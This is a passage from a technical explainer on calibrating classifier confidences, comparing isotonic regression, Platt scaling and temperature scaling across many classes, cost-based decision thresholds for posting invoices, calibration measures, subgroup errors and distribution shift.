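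The results were less dramatic on tabular data. Across 65 data sets with classical models, one-versus-rest Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.50 and isotonic regression by 0.45, compared with 0.41 for temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues also compared structured matrix scaling with the best one-versus-rest method, a smooth spline, on these data. The spline won more often on three-class problems, but structured matrix scaling overtook it as they added problems with four, five and six classes.

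### Why isotonic regression collapses with 1,000 classes

A calibration set of 25,000 ImageNet images, the size used in 2017, gives each of the 1,000 fits about 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones. By the same ranking argument as with two classes, a new image has a 1/26 chance, or 3.8%, of scoring below all 25 positives of its own class. When that happens, its true class usually gets a probability of 0, and rescaling leaves it at 0. The chance falls to 2.0% with 50 positives per class and 0.2% with 500. Because the risk depends on the number of positives in each class, a large calibration set gives little protection if it is spread over many classes.

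If software limits the penalty for a zero to 36, as scikit-learn does in double precision, zeros in 3.8% of cases add at most about 1.4 to the average log-loss. *CalArena* reports an increase of 4.6, so its calibration sets may have had fewer images per class, or its software may have allowed larger penalties. In the 2017 test the increase was only 0.29. The size of the increase depends heavily on the software, but no clipping limit could explain why the Brier score also got worse on ImageNet.

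The worse Brier score probably comes from noise in the block values. Each block's value is estimated from a few positives, and dividing by the sum makes the final probability depend on all 1,000 fits. If 999 wrong classes each get 0.0002 too much, the sum rises from 1 to about 1.2, and a correct 0.9 for the top class becomes 0.75. Platt scaling never outputs a zero, but it also has to estimate each class's slope and shift from about 25 positives. Temperature scaling uses all 25,000 images to estimate one number.

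### Many-class versions of isotonic regression

One remedy is to pool the classes and fit a single isotonic curve to all of them. Each calibration image then contributes $K$ pairs of a probability and a 0-or-1 label. On ImageNet, the curve would have 25,000 positives to learn from. The curve can create ties between classes but never reverses their order.

Pooling the classes assumes that the network makes the same kind of error on every class. In the three-class example, the network overrates A in particular. The pooled shares for outputs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so isotonic regression merges the last two into 0.45. This ties A with B in group 1 and with C in group 2, although C is eight times as common as A in group 2.

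Pooling doesn't solve the rescaling problem either, so Arad and Rosset build the division into the fit. Their main method chooses one non-decreasing function $g$ to minimize the log-loss of the final probabilities,

$$-\sum_{i} \ln \frac{g(p_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k} g(p_{i,k})},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the network's probability for class $k$ on example $i$. The division makes the problem non-convex, so pool-adjacent-violators no longer finds the minimum. They start from the blocks of the ordinary pooled fit, split some of them, and then repeatedly nudge the value of a random block. The search keeps changes that improve the fit and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

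Their second method sorts the classes from most to least probable and estimates the chance that the true class is among the top one, the top two, and so on. For an output of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The fitted chance must not decrease as either the running total or the number of classes included increases. The probability of the third-ranked class is the chance for the top three minus the chance for the top two.

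Arad and Rosset tested both methods on 75 models and seven image and text data sets. On ImageNet, the main method had the best log-loss for every network, and ordinary one-versus-rest isotonic regression always had the worst, behind even the uncorrected network. But temperature scaling had the better average rank on photographs of food, and matrix scaling did on Yelp reviews, where each class has plenty of examples. Their table therefore doesn't support their claim that the two methods are state of the art on log-loss across all the data sets. The sorted method often had the best top-class ECE but did poorly on log-loss, apparently because the differences between neighboring probabilities were sometimes close to zero.

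The results are promising, but they are mostly average ranks, which don't show how large the gains are. The comparison also didn't include one-versus-rest Platt scaling or structured matrix scaling. Berta and colleagues couldn't add the method to *CalArena* because they found no public implementation. On ImageNet, fitting took about 15 minutes for the main method and two hours for the sorted one, compared with seconds for temperature scaling.

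Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026), in *Brenier Isotonic Regression*, instead look for a version of "non-decreasing" that applies to whole vectors. Suppose two cases have outputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}'$ and corrected vectors $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{q}'$. They require

$$(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}')\cdot(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{q}') \ge 0,$$

along with a similar condition for every longer cycle of cases. With a single number per case, this is the ordinary rule that a higher output never gets a lower correction. The softmax function also satisfies it. In the three-class example, the outputs of the two groups differ by (0, 0.3, −0.3) and the true shares by (0.4, 0.3, −0.7). The product is 0.30, so a map of this kind could in principle reproduce the true shares, which neither the separate fits nor the pooled curve could do.

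The algorithm chooses a limited number of corrected vectors, such as 15 or 50, and assigns the calibration examples to them to minimize the total squared distance. Any such assignment satisfies the condition. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the squared error against the labels, and repeats. A new case gets the vector for its region, so the result resembles the blocks of ordinary isotonic regression, with regions in place of intervals.

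Bao and colleagues tested it on six small tabular data sets with three to six classes. For a small neural network, the version with 15 vectors had a lower calibration error than one-versus-rest isotonic regression on five of the six. On a data set about vehicles, the error was 0.177, compared with 0.199 for the one-versus-rest method and 0.294 without correction. But this error is binned over whole vectors, so merging cases can lower it, just as it can lower ECE. The researchers note that the measured error falls when they use very few vectors, because averaging the predictions hides the errors. Their main results don't compare the methods on log-loss or the Brier score.

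The method is currently too slow for large problems. On a data set with 10 classes and about 1,500 examples, fitting took 28 seconds with 15 vectors and more than four minutes with 50. The number of vectors usually has to exceed the number of classes, so ImageNet would need more than 1,000 vectors of 1,000 probabilities each. Berta and colleagues left the method out of *CalArena* for this reason.

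## When can the corrected confidence be trusted in a decision?

Suppose a network reads invoices, and a company either posts its answer to the accounts or sends the invoice to a clerk. The clerk's check costs €5 and catches every mistake. A wrong answer that goes through costs €500. If the answer is right with probability $p$, posting it has an expected cost of $500(1-p)$, so posting is cheaper than review when

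$$p > 1 - \frac{5}{500} = 0.99.$$

The same threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Posting a wrong answer costs €495 more than reviewing it, and reviewing a right answer wastes €5, so the threshold is 495/(495 + 5), or 0.99. Flores and colleagues state the general rule that the best threshold for a calibrated model equals the relative cost of acting wrongly. The inputs are often rough estimates. If a mistake might cost from €250 to €1,000, the threshold lies between 0.98 and 0.995. With the original costs, if the clerk catches only 80% of mistakes, review is worth less and the threshold falls to 0.9875.

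Sharma (2026) notes in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* that the expected loss from a wrong decision is proportional to how far the true probability is from the threshold. Here the loss is €500 times that distance. Reviewing an answer certain to be right wastes €5, while posting one with a true probability of 0.90 loses €45. Overconfidence near the top of the probability range is therefore much more expensive than underconfidence.

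### Where each map reaches 0.99

With a single threshold, only one feature of a calibration map matters, namely the logit at which the corrected probability reaches 0.99. Two maps that reach it at the same logit lead to the same decisions, however much they differ elsewhere. These are the cutoffs for the ten running examples, treating a positive label as a right answer:

| | Logit at which the probability reaches 0.99 |
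|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 2.0 |
| Uncorrected network | 4.6 |
| Platt scaling, plain labels | 6.6 |
| Platt scaling, softened targets | 11.3 |
| Venn–Abers | never |

The company would post an invoice with a logit of 3 under isotonic regression and review it under every other method. Isotonic regression's cutoff depends on three examples. Platt scaling's cutoffs are extrapolated, because they lie above 4, the highest logit in the calibration set. Changing the plain-label slope by one standard error in either direction moves the cutoff to 4.1 or 17. Even with a much larger calibration set, isotonic regression's cutoff can depend on a few examples and Platt scaling's can be extrapolated.

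If the top block of an isotonic regression has 50 examples, all of them right, the regression assigns that block a probability of 1. With a true error rate of $e$, the chance of 50 right answers in a row would be $(1-e)^{50}$. This falls to 5% at $e = 1 - 0.05^{1/50}$, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%. At that rate, posting costs an average of €29 per invoice, compared with €5 for review.

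The limit holds even though the algorithm used the labels to choose where this block starts. Choosing a group that way usually makes such a limit too optimistic, but this block is the run of right answers from the top of the list down to the first mistake, and a run of 50 or more still has a probability of $(1-e)^{50}$. If the error rate varies within the block, the limit applies to its average, so the rate could be higher for invoices at the lower end.

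The block would need 299 examples without a mistake to bring the 95% limit on the error rate down to 1%. Venn–Abers prediction, which repairs the ends of the isotonic map, gives at most 0.981 for the block of 50, so the company would review these invoices. It estimates the probability better, but it doesn't provide a safety margin, because it reaches 0.99 once 98 right answers lie below the new case, even though the 95% limit is still 3% at that point.

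With Platt scaling, the curve at the highest confidences is mostly an extrapolation from examples with moderate confidence. The method estimates a slope and an intercept from the whole calibration set, and the most confident examples contribute little to either. For a network that is already calibrated, an example with a confidence of 0.999 carries about a ninth as much information about the slope as one with a confidence of 0.92.

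The extrapolation fails if accuracy levels off. Suppose 2% of invoices contain an error that the network cannot detect, so its accuracy never exceeds 98%, however large the logit. A sigmoid with a positive slope still reaches 0.99 at some logit, and 0.999 at a larger one. Invoices posted at these confidences cost at least €10 each on average, twice the cost of review. A larger calibration set would not fix this.

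Isotonic regression also goes wrong here, but the problem affects a smaller share of invoices as the calibration set grows. With a 2% error rate among the highest logits, the run of right answers at the top averages 49 examples and reaches 50 or more about 36% of the time. That run doesn't get longer as the calibration set grows, and the blocks below it settle near 0.98.

### Which score is the better guide?

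Log-loss gives extra weight to decision thresholds near 0 or 1, so it is usually the better guide to decisions made at those thresholds. The Brier score is the better guide at thresholds nearer the middle, where a few very confident mistakes would dominate a comparison based on log-loss.

For example, suppose every invoice has a true probability of 0.98 and the map gives 0.99. The company posts them all and pays an average of €10 per invoice instead of €5. The excess Brier score is only 0.0001, the same as for predicting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.5. The excess log-loss is 0.0039 for the invoices and 0.0002 for the 0.51 prediction.

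Neither score is precise enough to settle a decision at one known threshold. Sharma proves that the average decision loss can be as large as the square root of the excess Brier score, in units where the costs of the two errors add up to 1. The invoice example reaches this limit, because the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01, and 1% of €500 is €5.

Sharma also compared log-loss and the Brier score as objectives for fitting a simple logistic model to simulated data, with decision thresholds spread over most of the range. Log-loss gave slightly better decisions when the model had the correct form. The Brier score did better when the true curve had another shape, with a worst-case decision loss of 0.0170 against 0.0177 for log-loss. Both differences are small, and the test covered only two artificial problems.

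A better log-loss does not guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. Platt scaling fitted on a different task improved the judges' average log-loss. But when the researchers fitted one map on all the other tasks together and accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The map pushed many confidences below the threshold, which reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%.

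If the threshold is known, cost is the most direct measure. The company can calculate it on a test set by adding €5 for each invoice reviewed and €500 for each wrong invoice posted. The scores are more useful when several users have different thresholds, or when nobody knows the costs yet.

### A guarantee that Platt scaling cannot have

Some theoretical results seem to favor isotonic regression. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a correction cannot guarantee good calibration for every possible data distribution, however many calibration examples it uses, if it is one-to-one, meaning that it always gives different probabilities to different outputs. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration are one-to-one, so they cannot offer this guarantee.

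Two imaginary worlds illustrate why. In one, every case has a 50% chance of being positive, whatever its logit. In the other, the logit scale is divided into billions of tiny slices, and the cases in each slice are either all positive or all negative, with no pattern from one slice to the next. A calibration set of 1,000 examples would almost never contain two from the same slice, so it would look the same in both worlds.

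Consider a dataset in which half of all cases are positive, and a Platt map that gives each logit a slightly different output near 0.5. The map does well if the frequency of positives is 0.5 at every logit, but it is wrong by about 0.5 everywhere if the frequency at each logit is 0 or 1. A map that gives every case exactly 0.5 is calibrated under both conditions. This guarantee is possible because the map merges all the outputs into one value, and half of the cases with that value are positive.

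The proof also shows that if a one-to-one correction must keep its error within some margin with 95% probability for every distribution, that margin must be at least 22.5 percentage points, however many examples the engineer collects.

This is a worst-case result, and nobody expects a trained network to behave like the sliced world. If the true log-odds are a linear function of the logit, Platt scaling converges to the right probabilities. The theorem also depends on a fragile property, that Platt scaling maps different logits to different probabilities. Rounding the output to two decimals gives nearby logits the same probability, so the theorem no longer applies, even though the probabilities hardly change.

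Isotonic regression does merge outputs, but whether it had such a guarantee was an open question until Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved one for yes-or-no outcomes in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*. They first bound the number of blocks. Each block's value is a fraction whose denominator is at most the block's size, and no two blocks share a value. Few fractions have small denominators (0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on), so a map with many blocks must have some large ones. Ten examples allow at most five blocks, and the running data set has four. For $n$ examples, the maximum is about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ when $n$ is large.

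With at most 89 blocks for 1,000 examples, the blocks average at least 11 examples each, so their frequencies cannot all be pure noise. Rossellini and colleagues use this to bound the expected calibration error (ECE) on new data. The bound shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and holds for any shape of the true curve, even one that falls as the logit rises.

The rate is very slow, since halving $n^{-1/6}$ takes 64 times as many examples. The logarithmic factor increases that number further. The constants are also large. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound in the proof is about 9, although ECE cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 1.6 billion examples.

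Rossellini and colleagues think their bound is loose for ordinary data and expect the error to shrink as $n^{-1/3}$ when the true probability rises with the score. That rate fits the earlier large-sample estimate of a typical error of 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples. The guarantee also assumes that each new logit gets the value of one block. Scikit-learn draws sloping lines between blocks, so the proof does not strictly cover its version, though the difference is small when few cases fall in the gaps.

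For an engineer with a few thousand examples, the test results are much more informative than either theorem. In the two-class experiments by Berta and colleagues, Platt scaling on logits scored better on average than isotonic regression, even though it lacks isotonic regression's calibration guarantee. That guarantee also doesn't ensure that forecasts are useful, since a constant forecast at the base rate satisfies it too.

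### What a low calibration error buys

ECE limits how much someone can lose by treating the stated probabilities as correct. Suppose a group of cases has a stated probability of $\hat{p}$ but a true frequency of $c$, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. Replacing $\hat{p}$ with $c$ changes the expected payoff of any action by at most $|\hat{p}-c|$. The chosen action can be that much worse than it looked and the best alternative that much better, so the loss is at most $2|\hat{p}-c|$. Averaged over all cases, the loss is at most twice the ECE.

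*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) credits this bound to Hu and Wu (2024). It holds for every decision problem with payoffs in that range. But it compares the decision-maker only with someone who sees the same stated probabilities and knows how often each one comes true, so it doesn't cover losses from a network that separates right and wrong answers badly.

In the invoice example, review costs the same whether or not the answer is right, so the bound on the loss can be halved to €500 times the ECE. An ECE of 0.01, which would be excellent for most networks, still allows a loss of €5 per invoice, as much as it costs to review one. The bound is therefore useful at a threshold of 0.99 only if the ECE is well below 0.01.

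The ECE is an average, so it can also be small when the highest-confidence predictions have a large error. If the top block holds 5% of invoices and its probability is 5.8 points too high, that error adds only 0.003 to the ECE.

An ECE this small is hard to measure. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that even a perfectly calibrated model can look badly calibrated on a finite sample if each prediction has only one outcome.

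A decision-maker can round the probabilities before acting, so that each rounded value has many outcomes. But by the cube-root rule given earlier, ignoring constants, 1,000 examples are enough for only about 10 bins, which are too coarse to distinguish 0.99 from 0.95. Bins one percentage point wide would require about a million examples. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure with softer bins that needs fewer examples, but testing only the threshold in use is simpler.

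### A measure that concentrates on confident mistakes

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure for the top of the range, the Calibrated Size Ratio. It divides each mistake by the error probability that the model had allowed for, then averages over all $N$ answers:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong answers}} \frac{1}{1-\text{confidence}}.$$

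A mistake at a confidence of 0.9 adds 10 to the sum, and one at 0.999 adds 1,000. For a calibrated model, the expected ratio is 1. A ratio of 10 means the model made the mistakes expected from a calibrated model on ten times as many examples. On the ten running examples, the uncorrected network's ratio is 1.21. The ratio's standard deviation under perfect calibration is 1.31, so there is no sign of overconfidence.

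Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied the measure to XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on 15 data sets. They counted how often the ratio exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation, and by more than three.

| | More than one standard deviation | More than three |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

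Chance alone would put about 2 of 15 calibrated models above the lower limit, so Platt scaling's 3 are no evidence of a problem. With isotonic regression, 10 models were above the higher limit, which is clear evidence of one. Its average ratio was 326,167, but the size of that number means little. The formula gives infinity for a mistake at a confidence of 1, so the average depends on how close to 1 the software lets a probability get.

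The study mostly confirms the problem with all-correct blocks and offers little evidence about the rest of the isotonic map. It included no neural networks, but the problem comes from the fitting algorithm and should affect them too. Platt scaling minimizes log-loss and isotonic regression minimizes squared error, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues seem wrong to blame methods designed to minimize ECE.

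### Averages hide groups

A perfectly calibrated probability of 0.99 describes only the average accuracy over the cases that receive it. If the network is right on 99% of all invoices, a map that gives every invoice 0.99 is calibrated, even though it gives the same 0.99 to a handwritten invoice that the network almost certainly misread.

The same problem can affect whole groups. Suppose 1,000 invoices get a confidence of 0.99 and 10 of the answers are wrong, which matches that confidence. Regular suppliers sent 900 of the invoices, with an error rate of 0.5%, and new suppliers sent the other 100, with an error rate of 5.5%. Posting an invoice from a new supplier costs €27.50 on average. Posting all 1,000 costs €5,000, the same as reviewing them all, while posting only those from regular suppliers and reviewing the rest costs €2,750.

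Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can detect a difference in calibration between groups, because the map receives only the network's output. An engineer who suspects a difference can fit a separate map for each group, or send one group to review regardless of confidence. Both options need labeled examples from that group, and small groups often have few.

### When the data change

Both methods also rely on new cases resembling the calibration set. Suppose wrong answers become three times as common relative to right ones, while the distribution of logits within each group stays the same. At a confidence of 0.99, the odds of a right answer then fall from 99:1 to 33:1, so the true probability is 0.971 and posting costs €14.70 per invoice on average. You couldn't detect the change from the network's confidence on a single invoice.

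*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarizes a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that corrections fitted after training fall short when the data change. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed better.

A 2026 study of models for satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the time-series study of the same name), fitted temperature scaling on clear images. Under heavy cloud, the correction barely changed the ECE, which was 0.403 with it and 0.400 without it. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that corrections designed for graph neural networks also fail under distribution shift.

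Hekler and colleagues tested four corrections, including temperature scaling and a form of isotonic regression. On clean ImageNet photographs, isotonic regression calibrated all six networks better than temperature scaling did. The difference shrank as they degraded the images, and at the worst level temperature scaling was better for the Vision Transformer. At the two worst levels, all four corrections made EVA's calibration worse.

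Correction also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected with the original procedure and not artificially damaged. But correction still worked well for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 and failed only on a set of unusually difficult photographs. It improved the calibration of a ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets.

Afrin and Shihab studied a larger change, in which language-model judges moved from one kind of task to another, such as from mathematics to summarization. They fitted each correction on one task and tested it on another, in 448 combinations of a judge and two tasks.

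| Correction | Share of cases in which the Brier score got worse |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling, other task | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, other task | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, other task | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | 9% |

These figures probably understate the risk for a good model. The judges' uncorrected Brier score averaged 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get, so almost any correction could improve it. With four stronger judges, Platt scaling from another task made the score worse in 55% of cases. But each calibration map was fitted to only 24 examples, so some of the harm comes from small samples rather than the change of task.

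No method can guarantee calibration on new, unlabeled data without an assumption about how the data changed. Gupta and colleagues analyze one such assumption, that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not. Under that assumption, an engineer can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. This weighting worked in an artificial test by Afrin and Shihab, where it cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. It had no effect between their real tasks, because the texts had so little in common that there were no similar examples to weight.

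### Checks before relying on a threshold

The engineer can first check the 0.99 threshold in a few minutes by finding the logit at which the map reaches 0.99 and counting the calibration examples above it. If isotonic regression reaches 0.99 through an all-correct block of 50, or Platt scaling reaches it beyond nearly all the data, the calibration set doesn't support the threshold. The two methods disagree about the invoices between their cutoffs, so those are the most useful to label next.

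The next step is to fix the cutoff, apply it to recent examples not used in fitting, and count the mistakes among those the system would have posted. The table shows how many posted cases are needed to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

| Mistakes found | Posted test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A good system can easily fail this test if the sample is small. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a mistake. About 2,000 posted cases would give it an 80% chance of passing.

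A cutoff can pass and still be in the wrong place. Suppose 1,800 of 2,000 posted invoices have an error rate of 0.2%, and the 200 just above the cutoff have a rate of 3%. The overall rate is under 0.5%, but posting those 200 costs €15 each instead of €5. Errors should therefore be counted separately for the cases nearest the cutoff and for any group whose error rate might plausibly differ. Checking ten groups at once raises the requirement to 528 posted cases without a mistake in each group, if all ten conclusions are to hold together with 95% confidence.

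The last check has to continue after launch. Nobody reviews the invoices that the system posts, so a rise in their error rate could go unnoticed for months. To detect it, the company can send a random 2% of them to a clerk. At 5,000 posted invoices a week, that is 100 checks for €500, the cost of a single mistake, and about three weeks of checks provide the 299 cases in the table. If the clerk finds too many mistakes, the company can review every invoice at €5 each until it has enough recent labels to refit the map. Sixteen labels were often enough to improve the judges' Brier scores, but they are too few for a threshold this high, because even 16 right answers out of 16 are compatible with an error rate of up to 17%.
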